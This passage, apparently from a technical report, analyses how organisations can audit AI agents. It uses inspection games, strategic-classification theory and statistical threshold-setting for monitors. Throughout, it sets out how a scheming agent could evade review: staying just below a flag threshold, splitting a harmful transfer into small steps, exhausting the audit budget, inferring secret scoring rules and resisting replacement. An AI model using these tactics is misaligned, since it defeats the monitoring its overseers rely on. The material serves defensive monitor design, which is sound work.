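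One of their examples gives a reason to add a safety margin to any calculated audit rate. Claimants entitled to 1 may falsely claim 2, and lose 4 if an audit exposes them. At an audit probability of one in four, they gain equally from lying and honesty, so they may all lie, and the auditor's worst-case payoff is 0.25. Just above one in four, they are all honest, and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875. Setting the rate slightly too low could therefore lose most of the benefit.

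### Audits that miss the attack or come too late

If an audit recognises a harmful action only 80% of the time, the attacker's expected gain under the best plan in the example rises from 27.3 to 30.9. The reviewers shift some effort from medium actions to high-privilege ones, which they now audit 86% of the time.

The plan has to change if audits catch only half of the harmful actions. Even if reviewers audit every high-privilege action once, the attacker still gains 50 by misusing one. Reviewers have to check some actions twice to reduce that gain. If a second reviewer catches half of what the first one missed, the best plan is to audit every high-privilege action once, half of them a second time, and one in eight medium actions. This limits the attacker's gain to 37.5. The extra reviews achieve much less if the second reviewer tends to miss the same things as the first.

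Reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to check each action. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers how an inspector should divide its resources between two countries. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should split its effort between both countries according to a fixed plan. If each unit adds more than the one before, the inspector should concentrate on one country chosen at random. A reviewer of agents' work might face the second situation when a quick look at a long session would reveal almost nothing, while an hour's reading would expose the attack. Fully reviewing a few randomly chosen sessions would then be better than quickly checking many.

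Timing is a more serious problem. The example assumed that an audited attack gains nothing, which is true only if the reviewer can stop or reverse the action. If reviews come afterwards, an attacker planning a single irreversible action can ignore the audit rates unless being caught carries a penalty. This is another reason to hold such actions until they have been reviewed.

### More than one attack

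Von Stengel's model allows for repeated violations. There are $n$ periods and $m$ inspections. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period, and detection ends the game. The inspectee keeps what it gained earlier. If each successful violation is worth 1 and a caught one costs the inspectee $b$, the expected gain is

$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{S}\ \text{for one planned violation,}\qquad \frac{\binom{n}{m+1}}{S}\ \text{for as many as possible,}\qquad S=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}b^{\,m-i}.$$

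With ten days, two inspections and no penalty except that the game ends ($b=0$), one planned violation gains 0.8 on average, which is the chance of choosing a day without an inspection. An inspectee that violates as often as possible gains 2.7. If the inspector caught violations but let the inspectee carry on, the inspectee could violate every day and gain 8. Ending the game therefore removes about two thirds of the gain, even with no added penalty. Adding a penalty equal to the reward ($b=1$) lowers the 2.7 only to 2.1.

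The inspector's best schedule in this model does not depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with, which helps because an auditor rarely knows what it has missed. But in the model, every period offers the inspectee the same opportunity. When some actions are worth more than others, the best schedule depends heavily on the number of attacks.

In the worked example, the best rule against a single attack never audits low-privilege actions. An agent that can attack repeatedly could misuse all 1,500 of them in a day, gaining 15,000 with no risk of being caught. Suppose instead that the agent can keep attacking until an audit catches it, and that the organisation then shuts it down. Let $g$ now be its total expected gain. If an attack escapes audit, the agent keeps $w$ and is free to continue, which is worth another $g$. So $g=(1-a)(w+g)$, which gives

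$$a=\frac{w}{w+g}.$$

With 200 audits, $g$ is about 167, and the audit probabilities are 38% for high-privilege actions, 19% for medium and 6% for low. Low-privilege actions now take 85 of the 200 audits, up from none. These rates would be poor against an agent that plans only one attack, because it could expect to gain about 62 from a high-privilege action. An organisation therefore has to decide whether it worries more about one large loss or a long series of small ones, or accept a compromise.

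The figure of 167 also assumes that the reviewers finish each audit, and the organisation shuts the agent down, before the next attack. If results come a day later, the agent can keep attacking for that day. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes a similar limit in its models, the "critical time", which is the longest an illegal activity may go undetected without defeating the purpose of the agreement.

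The shutdown also has to remove the attacker. An organisation may run a hundred copies of one model. If the fault lies in the model, stopping the copy that an audit caught leaves the other 99 running, and restarting that copy from the same model brings the attacker back. The audit result should count as evidence against every copy, at least until someone establishes whether the cause was the model or something particular to that session, such as a planted instruction.

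### Deterrence by penalty

Suppose that an audit, besides cancelling the gain, costs the attacker a penalty $F$. An attack is then worth $(1-a)w-aF$, and it stops being profitable when

$$a\ge\frac{w}{w+F}.$$

The formula has the same form as the one for repeated attacks, because an attacker that is shut down loses the value of its future attacks. With 200 audits, a penalty of about 167 is enough to make every attack in the example unprofitable. With no penalty, the organisation would have to audit all 2,000 actions to do the same. A penalty of 100 would cut the expected gain from a single attack from 27.3 to 5.9, which would not completely deter the attacker.

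A larger penalty can therefore substitute for audits. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never makes the auditor worse off in their model, because the auditor can audit less while leaving everyone's incentives unchanged. But their model doesn't account for any harm the penalty causes. Blocki and colleagues, building on Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment, include this harm. For example, a hospital that threatens harsh punishments may create a fearful workplace where people get less done.

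False alarms are a further problem. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study an inspector who announces its procedures in advance and sometimes raises false alarms. Under assumptions they call reasonable, the inspectee then obeys the rules. But if the inspectee always obeys, every alarm is false, and an organisation that shut down an agent at every alarm would shut down only harmless agents.

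### What a penalty could mean for an AI agent

A fine deters an employee who wants to keep the money, but an AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose. Su proposes a system in which an agent has a computing budget, a level of authority and a record of service to lose. If an audit exposes a false claim of success, the system takes back the payment and records a failure, and a verified incident also lowers the agent's authority. Replacing the agent wipes out its record of service.

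Su argues that a consequence works as an incentive only if it depends on verified results and changes what the agent can do or receive. A prompt that only promises a bonus for good work does not meet these conditions. Across 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks, such prompts had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. The experiment measured success at ordinary tasks, so it does not show whether a real threat of demotion would stop a model from cheating. Su's simulated agents cheat less under the full system, but they follow a formula that makes them respond to incentives.

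Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes, overeagerness, hijacking by an outsider, and an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Even a real penalty would do little about the first two, because the agent probably isn't weighing the chance of an audit. An outsider who hijacks an agent with planted instructions loses little if that agent is demoted, and can try again with another one. An agent with its own goal might behave better under threat of shutdown if it expected to achieve more by staying in service. But it might also behave well only until a sufficiently valuable opportunity came along, or attack shortly before a replacement it knew was coming.

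Su's analysis reaches a similar conclusion about replacement. An agent with no future in its role has no future rewards to lose, so only immediate consequences can influence it. Su proposes making continued service valuable through deferred rewards and greater authority for agents with a good record. This gives the organisation something to take away, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid being replaced. Su accepts that any such scheme would have to limit that motive.

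It is safer to assume a penalty of zero when planning audits. An attacker that is caught then loses at most the chance to try again, so no audit rate within the budget will make a single attack unprofitable. Audits can still stop some attacks before they do harm and remove an attacker before it acts again. In the worked example, 200 audits before execution reduce the expected gain from a single attack from 100 to 27.3, even with no penalty to deter the agent.

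## How a scoring rule can be exploited, and what theory recommends

An audit game lets the attacker choose which action to misuse, but treats the stakes and audit rate of each action as fixed. A contextual risk score also depends on facts an agent can change, such as how it words a request, so an attacker may keep the action it wants and alter the score instead.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard model of this problem. It starts from the finding that students do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact to select students, it would soon stop being useful, because parents can cheaply buy books that nobody reads.

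### The model

A scorer publishes a rule $f$, which assigns either 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected) to every possible description of a case. The scored party starts with the description $x$ and can change it to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. It chooses

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_y\,[\,f(y)-c(x,y)\,].$$

Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (1) is worth 2, so a party facing rejection changes its features only if it can reach an accepted description for less than 2. The scorer anticipates this and looks for the rule $f$ that maximises $\Pr[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))]$, where $h(x)$ is the correct answer for the original description $x$. In an audit scheme, "accepted" means the monitor does not flag the action.

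Suppose a monitor scores actions from 0 to 100, and harmful actions would score at least 60 if agents didn't try to lower their scores. Lowering a score reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1 per point, and being flagged reduces it by 2, so the agent will lower a score by any amount less than 20 points to avoid a flag. If the monitor flags scores of 60 or more, every harmful action with an original score below 80 avoids a flag. If the threshold is 40, every harmful action is flagged, because even one that starts at 60 would have to drop more than 20 points.

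In the model, lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 adds no false alarms, because harmless parties also lower their scores. A party whose harmless action would have scored 55 gets it below 40 and avoids the flag. But an honest AI agent probably isn't trying to lower its score. If 400 of the day's harmless actions score 60 or more and another 1,600 score between 40 and 60, the lower threshold raises the number of false alarms from 400 to 2,000.

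The scorer also has to know how much those being scored would lose by changing each attribute. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of the revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute. Removing a link to malware is expensive, for example, because it defeats the purpose of the message. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were substantially wrong and the spammers gamed the system only a little.

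Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, but proved that the general problem is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to rules that are only locally optimal (no small change would improve them). No efficient method can always find such a rule unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. An organisation should therefore expect theory to provide principles for a good score, but not the exact weights.

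### Why manipulable features deserve less weight

One such principle concerns how strongly a score should respond to data that the scored party can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who estimates a trait $\eta$ from an observation $x$. For an audit, let $\eta$ be how safe an action really is. The scored party wants a high estimate and inflates the observation to get one:

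$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma,\qquad \text{estimate}=\beta x+\beta_0.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the observation, $m$ is how easy the observation is to manipulate, and $\gamma$ is the party's ability or willingness to manipulate it. A larger weight makes manipulation more rewarding, so parties do more of it.

In the paper's main example, $m$ is 1, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best choice of $\beta_0$, the expected squared error is $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$. The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in safety, and the second is the error that manipulation adds.

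| How the designer sets the weight | Weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the observation | 0 | 1 |
| Uses its raw predictive value | 1 | 1 |
| Refits the rule until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who measures the observation's predictive value before anyone manipulates it will choose a weight of 1. Once parties start manipulating the observation, this rule does no better than ignoring it. Refitting the rule to the manipulated data lowers the weight to 0.5. Parties then manipulate less, so the next refit raises the weight to 0.8, and after further refits it settles at 0.68.

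The best weight is even lower than 0.68. The rule fits the current data best at 0.68, so a slightly smaller weight worsens the fit only a little. Lowering the weight also reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative, and near 0.68 this benefit is larger than the loss of fit.

The designer can keep this benefit only by committing to the lower weight. Once parties have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 fits the resulting data best. A team that routinely retrains its monitor on recent audit results would therefore raise the weight, and manipulation would increase again. To prevent this, the team could set a maximum weight for each manipulable feature before it retrains. Commitment adds little in this example because refitting alone achieves most of the improvement, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can add much more under other assumptions.

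The argument does not hold if every party inflates the observation by the same amount, because the designer can subtract that amount. Information is lost only when parties inflate it by different amounts. An organisation that runs many copies of one model might therefore be able to correct for manipulation that all the copies share, but not for one copy that manipulates more than the rest.

Another exception occurs when the most dangerous parties also manipulate the most. Mild manipulation then narrows the gap between safe and dangerous actions without hiding it, and the best weight can be higher than the raw predictive value. If the correlation between safety and manipulation is −0.8, this happens when the spread that manipulation adds at a weight of 1 is less than 40% of the natural spread in safety. The best weight is still below the one that refitting would reach. A designer who mainly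 wants to discover who manipulates may also prefer a large weight, because it gives parties more reason to manipulate.

### Several features at once

A contextual risk score uses several features, and some are easier to manipulate than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies how to combine them. A feature deserves more weight if its undistorted value accurately predicts the trait being scored, and less if parties differ widely in their ability to distort it.

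Suppose two features are equally informative about a trait, with errors as large as the variation in the trait. If nobody could distort either feature, each would get a weight of 1/3. Now suppose nobody can distort the first, but parties vary greatly in how well they can distort the second, with a standard deviation of 5 in the model's units. Ball's formula for a scorer who can fully commit gives weights of about 0.42 and 0.17, respectively. The expected squared error is then 0.39, compared with 0.50 if the scorer ignores the second feature and 0.64 if both weights stay at 1/3. The second feature therefore improves the score when its weight is reduced to 0.17, but makes it worse at the original weight.

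Ball also considers a decision-maker who cannot commit to a rule and sees only a total score designed by someone else. The best score gives some features less weight, and others more, than the decision-maker would choose after seeing the features separately. The decision-maker cannot correct the weights from the total alone. Ball proves that this arrangement usually gives more accurate decisions than showing the decision-maker every feature. An organisation could apply this by showing only the total score to whoever selects the audits, though the reviewer who carries out an audit would still need the details.

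### What an agent can change

The organisation controls some inputs to the score, and the agent controls others.

| Input | Who determines it | What changing it costs an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege an action uses | The organisation, through its permissions | The attacker gives up the extra power |
| Sensitivity of the data or system | The organisation, through its classification | The attacker has to choose a less valuable target |
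| Recipient of money or data | The agent | The attacker may lose what it wanted |
| Size and timing of each step | The agent | Often only delay |
| Explanation of the action | The agent | Almost nothing |

An agent can still lower its privilege score by using an account with fewer permissions, but that also reduces the harm it can do. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) calls this kind of change improvement and distinguishes it from gaming, which changes only what the scorer observes. Giving a reassuring explanation is gaming, because it doesn't make the action any less dangerous. At least one classifier in use therefore ignores the agent's explanations.

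Privilege and sensitivity are reliable inputs only if the agent cannot edit the records they come from. An agent with permission to reclassify a database could make its later actions look less serious, so the organisation should not give that permission to the agents it audits.

Instead of reducing a feature's weight, an organisation can often check the feature. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsely report assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs the applicant 2, half from losing the loan and half from a penalty. If the lender checks 5% of reports, lying costs $0.2+0.05\times 2=0.3$ on average, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. Once the lender checks at least 20% of reports, lying no longer costs less than earning the credential, and the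 lender can use the asset report in its score again.

Without the penalty, the required rate doubles to 40%, which matters because an AI agent may face no penalty. But software can check some of an agent's claims every time. If an agent says that a user approved a payment, the monitor can look for the approval in a log that the agent cannot edit. The monitor has no such record of the agent's intentions, so claims about them should get little or no weight.

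Checks can also wrongly accuse honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that once checks are frequent enough to stop all gaming, more of them only increase the number of these false accusations. This result depends on the checks deterring gaming. If no penalty deters an agent, extra checks can still catch harmful actions, and the organisation has to weigh that benefit against the honest work they interrupt.

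### Staying below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives an agent a strong reason to lower its score to just below the threshold. In the example with a threshold of 60, an agent that lowers its score from 61 to 59 gives up 0.2 and removes all risk of an audit. Inspectors in other fields have seen people keep just below a limit.

The remedy is to audit some actions below the threshold at random. The organisation can spread these audits evenly to find mistakes in the score, or concentrate them at the scores an attacker is most likely to move to. Suppose the audit probability rises steadily from zero at a score of 40 to 100% at 60, or 5 percentage points per point of score. If avoiding an audit is worth 2 to the agent, lowering the score by one point gains it at most $2\times 0.05=0.1$, the same amount it loses by making the change. The agent therefore can't benefit from lowering its score,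 so every harmful action keeps its original score of at least 60 and is audited.

If the 1,600 harmless actions scoring between 40 and 60 are evenly spread, reviewers audit about 800 of them. With the 400 above 60, that makes 1,200 audits a day, compared with 2,000 for a fixed threshold of 40. An organisation that could do only 100 audits a day would have to divide every probability by 12. The agent would still gain nothing by lowering its score, but a harmful action would have only about an 8% chance of being audited.

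The calculation also depends on the cost of manipulating the score. If lowering the score by a point costs only 0.05, the audit probability has to rise half as fast, and random audits have to cover scores from 20 to 60. If it costs nothing, no gradual increase will work. Random audits can therefore supplement a score built on features that are hard to change, but they cannot substitute for such features.

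### Dividing one harm among many actions

Scoring each action separately can also miss harm that an agent spreads over many actions. Suppose a harmful transfer has an expected loss of £5,000. If the agent divides it into 100 equal parts, each part has an expected loss of only £50 and may rank far down the audit queue. Chen found the same problem with small payments.

The organisation can add up scores over a session, but the scores should be expected losses, because the expected loss from several actions is always the sum of their separate expected losses, even if the actions have a common cause. Probabilities of harm do not add up in this way. If a hundred actions each have a 1% probability of harm, and all of them depend on whether the same agent is an attacker, the probability that any is harmful may still be 1%.

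Session totals make long, honest sessions look risky. A session of 500 routine actions with an expected loss of £10 each also totals £5,000, and a reviewer needs much longer to read it. Ranking sessions by expected loss per minute of review reduces this problem, but routine work will still take up some of the budget. An attacker may also spread its actions over several sessions. Keeping totals for each account or affected system would address this, but the records would be longer and every total would include more honest activity.

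A sum can still be too low if actions do more damage together than separately. Two documents may each reveal little but together expose a secret. The organisation then has to estimate the stakes of the combination, which requires someone to think of it beforehand.

### Using up the audit budget

An agent can also keep a harmful action from review by raising the scores of harmless ones. If reviewers can audit 100 actions a day and always choose those with the highest scores, 100 harmless actions that outscore the harmful one will use up the day's budget. An overeager or faulty agent could cause the same problem by accident.

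A cap on the number of audits for each category, such as each agent or type of action, limits the damage. With a cap of 20, the other categories keep 80 audits. But the cap weakens review where flags are most common. If a category contains 150 harmless flags and one harmful action, reviewers who check 20 of the 151 at random have only a 13% chance of finding the harmful one. Choosing the top 20 by score would be worse if the attacker could make the harmless flags score higher than the harmful action.

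When actions need approval, the organisation can hold any over the cap until a reviewer is free. A flood of flags then delays actions but doesn't let any through unreviewed. The organisation can also pause an agent that suddenly produces far more flags than usual. Both measures make it easier for an outsider to disrupt useful work by triggering false alarms, so they suit high-stakes categories best.

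An attacker blocked in one way may try another, so remedies have to be chosen together. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse parties who can each fake more than one feature. If a party has two profitable ways to cheat, and deterring each requires a 50% chance of detection, spending the whole budget on one doesn't deter the party, because it can still use the other. They prove that choosing the best combination of checks under a fixed budget is computationally hard when different parties can fake different, overlapping sets of features. The problem becomes tractable if the organisation can buy extra checks at a known price and wants only to deter cheating. Paid overtime for reviewers would fit that version better than a fixed number of audits.

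### Keeping the rule secret

Keeping the weights and threshold secret can make a scoring rule harder to exploit, since an agent that doesn't know them cannot calculate the easiest way around them. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance, but they warn that it "is not a robust solution", because a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions.

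*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system. Its algorithm is secret, and campaigners collected data from the public to try to reconstruct it. An AI agent may not need such data. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) tested language models' advice on how people could raise their scores under a classifier. The models did not have the exact scoring function, but in most settings their advice raised scores about as much as the response that theory predicts.

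Secrecy also leaves the scorer uncertain about how parties will respond. Ghalme and colleagues measure this effect with the "price of opacity", which is the error rate when parties respond to their own estimate $\hat f$ of the rule, minus the error rate when they know the real rule $f$:

$$\text{price of opacity}=\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f).$$

Parties tend to move just far enough to be accepted, so a small mistake in estimating the boundary can leave many of them short of it, and the rule rejects them. In experiments on synthetic data and loan applications, secrecy sometimes reduced accuracy substantially, though it can also improve accuracy.

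For audits of AI agents, whether secrecy helps or hurts depends on who is trying to avoid a flag. Parties who misjudge a secret boundary would have been accepted if they had known where it was. Rejecting them is a mistake if they are creditworthy borrowers, but an auditor wants to flag them if they are attackers. If honest agents make no effort to lower their scores, most of those who misjudge the boundary will be attackers, and the case for publishing the rule is weaker than it is for loans.

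*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) identifies another drawback of repeatedly changing the rule. In its model, the parties being scored cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that replaced it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. This result applies to scorers who do not randomise, and it assumes that some fixed rule would make no mistakes. Few monitors meet that condition, but the result is a reason not to rely on frequent, unannounced changes to confuse an attacker.

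Keeping the rule secret also prevents outsiders from testing whether it overlooks a type of harm or flags one team's work unfairly, and people whose work it blocks cannot tell what to correct. The organisation can avoid part of this problem by giving the full rule to an independent examiner while keeping it out of the files and training data that agents can read. The examiner's copy may still leak, and agents can infer parts of the rule from which of their actions the organisation stops.

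The organisation can decide separately how much to disclose about the audit rate, the weights and the random draw. Announcing the rate may help because, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out, a party responds to the rate it expects. An agent that underestimates a hidden rate will be deterred less than it should be. The weights can stay confidential as an extra obstacle, provided the scheme would still work if they leaked. Only the draw has to remain secret until the agent has acted.

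## Setting thresholds from benign data alone

An organisation that reviews completed actions can wait until evening and read the 100 with the highest scores. If it holds actions for review before they run, it has to decide at once which ones need a reviewer, so it needs a score threshold. It usually has to choose this threshold from benign data, because its agents take thousands of apparently harmless actions a day and it has seen few or no real attacks.

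Review capacity determines what share of benign actions the threshold should flag. If reviewers can do 100 audits a day and agents take 100,000 actions a day, that share is about 0.1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also sets each monitor's threshold from its scores on benign records alone.

### What benign data can determine

Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of benign actions that score $t$ or less, and $F_1(t)$ the same share for harmful actions. With a threshold of $t$,

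$$\text{false positive rate}=1-F_0(t),\qquad \text{catch rate}=1-F_1(t).$$

Benign records provide information about $F_0$ but not about $F_1$. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of them. If harmful scores follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 4, that threshold catches 82% of attacks. If their mean is 3, it catches 46%, and if their mean is 2, it catches 14%. The benign data would look the same in all three cases, and an attacker who can lower its scores can partly choose which case applies.

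A threshold based on benign data has the advantage of not depending on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares such a threshold with one that minimises the total number of errors. In its example, the first stays at 1.65 and flags 5% of benign cases. When harmful cases are twice as common as benign ones, the second drops to 0.65 and flags about 26% of benign cases. The second threshold rises when attacks are rare. If harmful scores have a mean of 2 and one action in 100,000 is harmful, it is about 6.8 and flags almost nothing.

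### The empirical quantile

The simplest method is to score $n$ benign actions and choose the lowest threshold that no more than the target share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

$$\hat t=\min\Big\{t:\ \frac{\#\{i:\ s_i>t\}}{n}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

For a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is set so that ten of 10,000 benign records score above it. A different 10,000 records would give a different threshold. If the scores are independent, the true false positive rate exceeds 0.1% for 58% of such samples and lies between 0.06% and 0.17% for 90% of all samples. An organisation that planned for 100 false alarms a day could therefore get 170.

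In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a target false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate was above the target for about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

### A guarantee for one sample

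The goal of Neyman-Pearson classification is to miss as few harmful cases as possible while keeping the false positive rate below a fixed limit. Tong and colleagues' version starts with a finished monitor. The organisation scores $n$ benign actions that were not used to train it, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the $k$-th as the threshold.

The true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if this threshold is too low, which means that at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fell below the true cut-off for the top $\alpha$ of benign actions. Each score does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of exceeding the target is at most

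$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

The organisation picks the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is no more than the risk it accepts, $\delta$. The calculation requires records drawn independently from the same distribution as future benign actions, but that distribution can have any shape.

The highest score gives the most cautious threshold available. With $k=n$ the formula reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the method needs

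$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, the organisation needs at least 2,995 records, since $\log 0.05/\log 0.999=2{,}994.2$. A limit of 1% requires 299 records, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956.

With the minimum number of records, the threshold is higher than it needs to be. It flags 0.033% of benign actions on average, so reviewers with time for 100 audits would receive about 33 false alarms. More records allow a lower threshold with the same confidence:

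| Benign records | Threshold for 0.1% at 95% confidence | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied this method to monitors that read a language model's internal activations while it works as an agent. One test, on agents using business software through a browser, had 23 independent benign task types. A 10% false-alarm limit needs 29 and a 5% limit needs 59, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

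### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is compared with the benign sample. If higher scores are more suspicious, its formula is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The monitor flags the action if $p(x)\le\alpha$. If the new action is benign and comes from the same source as the $n$ records, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the records are not independent, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

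A target of 0.1% now needs only 999 records, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ records is $1/(n+1)$. But the guarantee is weaker. Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that it holds on average over all the samples an organisation might have collected, but a real organisation has one sample and keeps using it. With 999 independent records, 37% of organisations would have a true rate above 0.1%, and one in 20 would have a rate of about 0.3% or more.

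For continuous scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with a relative spread of roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of benign records and $\alpha$ is the target rate. Reducing that spread to 10% for a target of 0.1% takes about 100,000 records. Bates and colleagues also give a correction that makes the p-values valid at all thresholds simultaneously, with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 records and 90% confidence, it raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the monitor could no longer flag anything at a target of 0.1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) offers the same choice between control on average and control with high confidence, and notes that the second typically needs more data.

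P-values can also limit the share of flags that are false. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the organisation sorts the day's $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ at which the p-value is no more than $iq/m$, and flags everything up to there. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of flags that are false below $q$, averaged over benign samples. The procedure addresses the base-rate problem only if the organisation has a great deal of benign data. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and nothing else stands out, then with $q$ set to 50% the harmful action is flagged only if its p-value is 1 in 200,000 or less. The organisation would need 199,999 benign records, and the harmful action would have to outscore all of them.

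### Extending the tail

The methods so far use only scores that the organisation has observed. Extreme value theory estimates how often scores would exceed a level that few or none of them have reached. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, set a preliminary threshold $t$, usually one that 2% of scores exceed, and measure how far each of those scores lies beyond it. For most common distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if $t$ is high enough:

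$$P(X-t>x\mid X>t)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the excesses and $\gamma$ describes how slowly the tail thins out. If $N_t$ of $n$ scores exceed $t$, the threshold that a share $q$ of scores should exceed is

$$z_q\approx t+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left(\Big(\frac{qn}{N_t}\Big)^{-\gamma}-1\right).$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 scores exceed 60, and the fit gives $\sigma=5$ and $\gamma=0.1$. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, the threshold is about 95. The order-statistic method would need 30 times as many records for that rate.

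The saving depends on $\gamma$, but an estimate of $\gamma$ from 20 excesses has a standard error of about 0.25. Changing $\gamma$ by that much in either direction, with $\sigma$ unchanged, gives thresholds of 78 and 137. If the true $\gamma$ were 0.35, the threshold of 95 would flag 0.058% of benign actions, nearly six times the target.

Siffer and colleagues tested the method on network traffic, looking for scans that send many connection requests. They fitted it to the last 1,000 measurements of one day and ran it on the next day's traffic. With $q$ at 0.01%, it caught 86% of malicious flows with a false positive rate below 4%. The false positive rate is not directly comparable to $q$, because $q$ applied to 50-millisecond windows and the researchers then flagged every flow in a flagged window.

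Researchers have since used similar reasoning to predict how language models behave. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small evaluation to a much larger deployment. Its forecasts were often accurate, though it warns that an evaluation may be too small to reveal the extreme tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of $n$ future queries will carry a risk above a given level. Both papers forecast a model's outputs, so they are indirect evidence about a monitor's scores. Gao avoids extrapolation and sets no threshold when there are too few records. This is safer when someone can review every action in the meantime. Nobody can review 100,000 actions a day, so at that volume an extrapolated threshold is a reasonable start until more records arrive.

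| Method | Guarantee | Fewest records for a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantile | None for a finite sample | About 1,000 |
| Conformal p-value | At most 0.1% on average over samples | 999 |
| Order statistic | At most 0.1% with 95% confidence | 2,995 |
| Extreme-value fit | Approximate, if the tail has the assumed shape | About 1,000 in Siffer and colleagues' tests |

### Monitors that give the same score to many actions

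Language models asked for a probability tend to give round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had three models score emails for signs of phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 used 11 different scores and GPT-4o used 10, while BERT, an older, smaller model the researchers had trained for the task, used 1,176.

They then set thresholds for a false positive rate of 1%, using 2,000 legitimate emails and conformal p-values. For Claude, a threshold tuned in the usual way on mixed data flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of the bad ones, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the conformal threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails, but the share of bad emails it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because no available threshold came closer to 1% without the risk of exceeding it. Averaging three GPT-4o runs with some randomness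 produced 105 different scores and raised the catch rate to 73.2%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

Ties at the maximum score are worse. If 2% of benign actions receive that score, any threshold that flags something flags at least 2% of benign actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this minimum the saturation floor. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures in agents' work, had a similar problem. At a nominal 10% false-alarm allowance, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alert because too many successful sessions had reached the highest risk level.

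The organisation can instead flag a random share of the tied actions. When Bista and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's catch rate rose to 80%, but chance affected 17% of all decisions. They preferred fixed decisions so that analysts would see the same result each time. Randomness is less of a drawback for audits, because the selection should be unpredictable anyway.

### Drift

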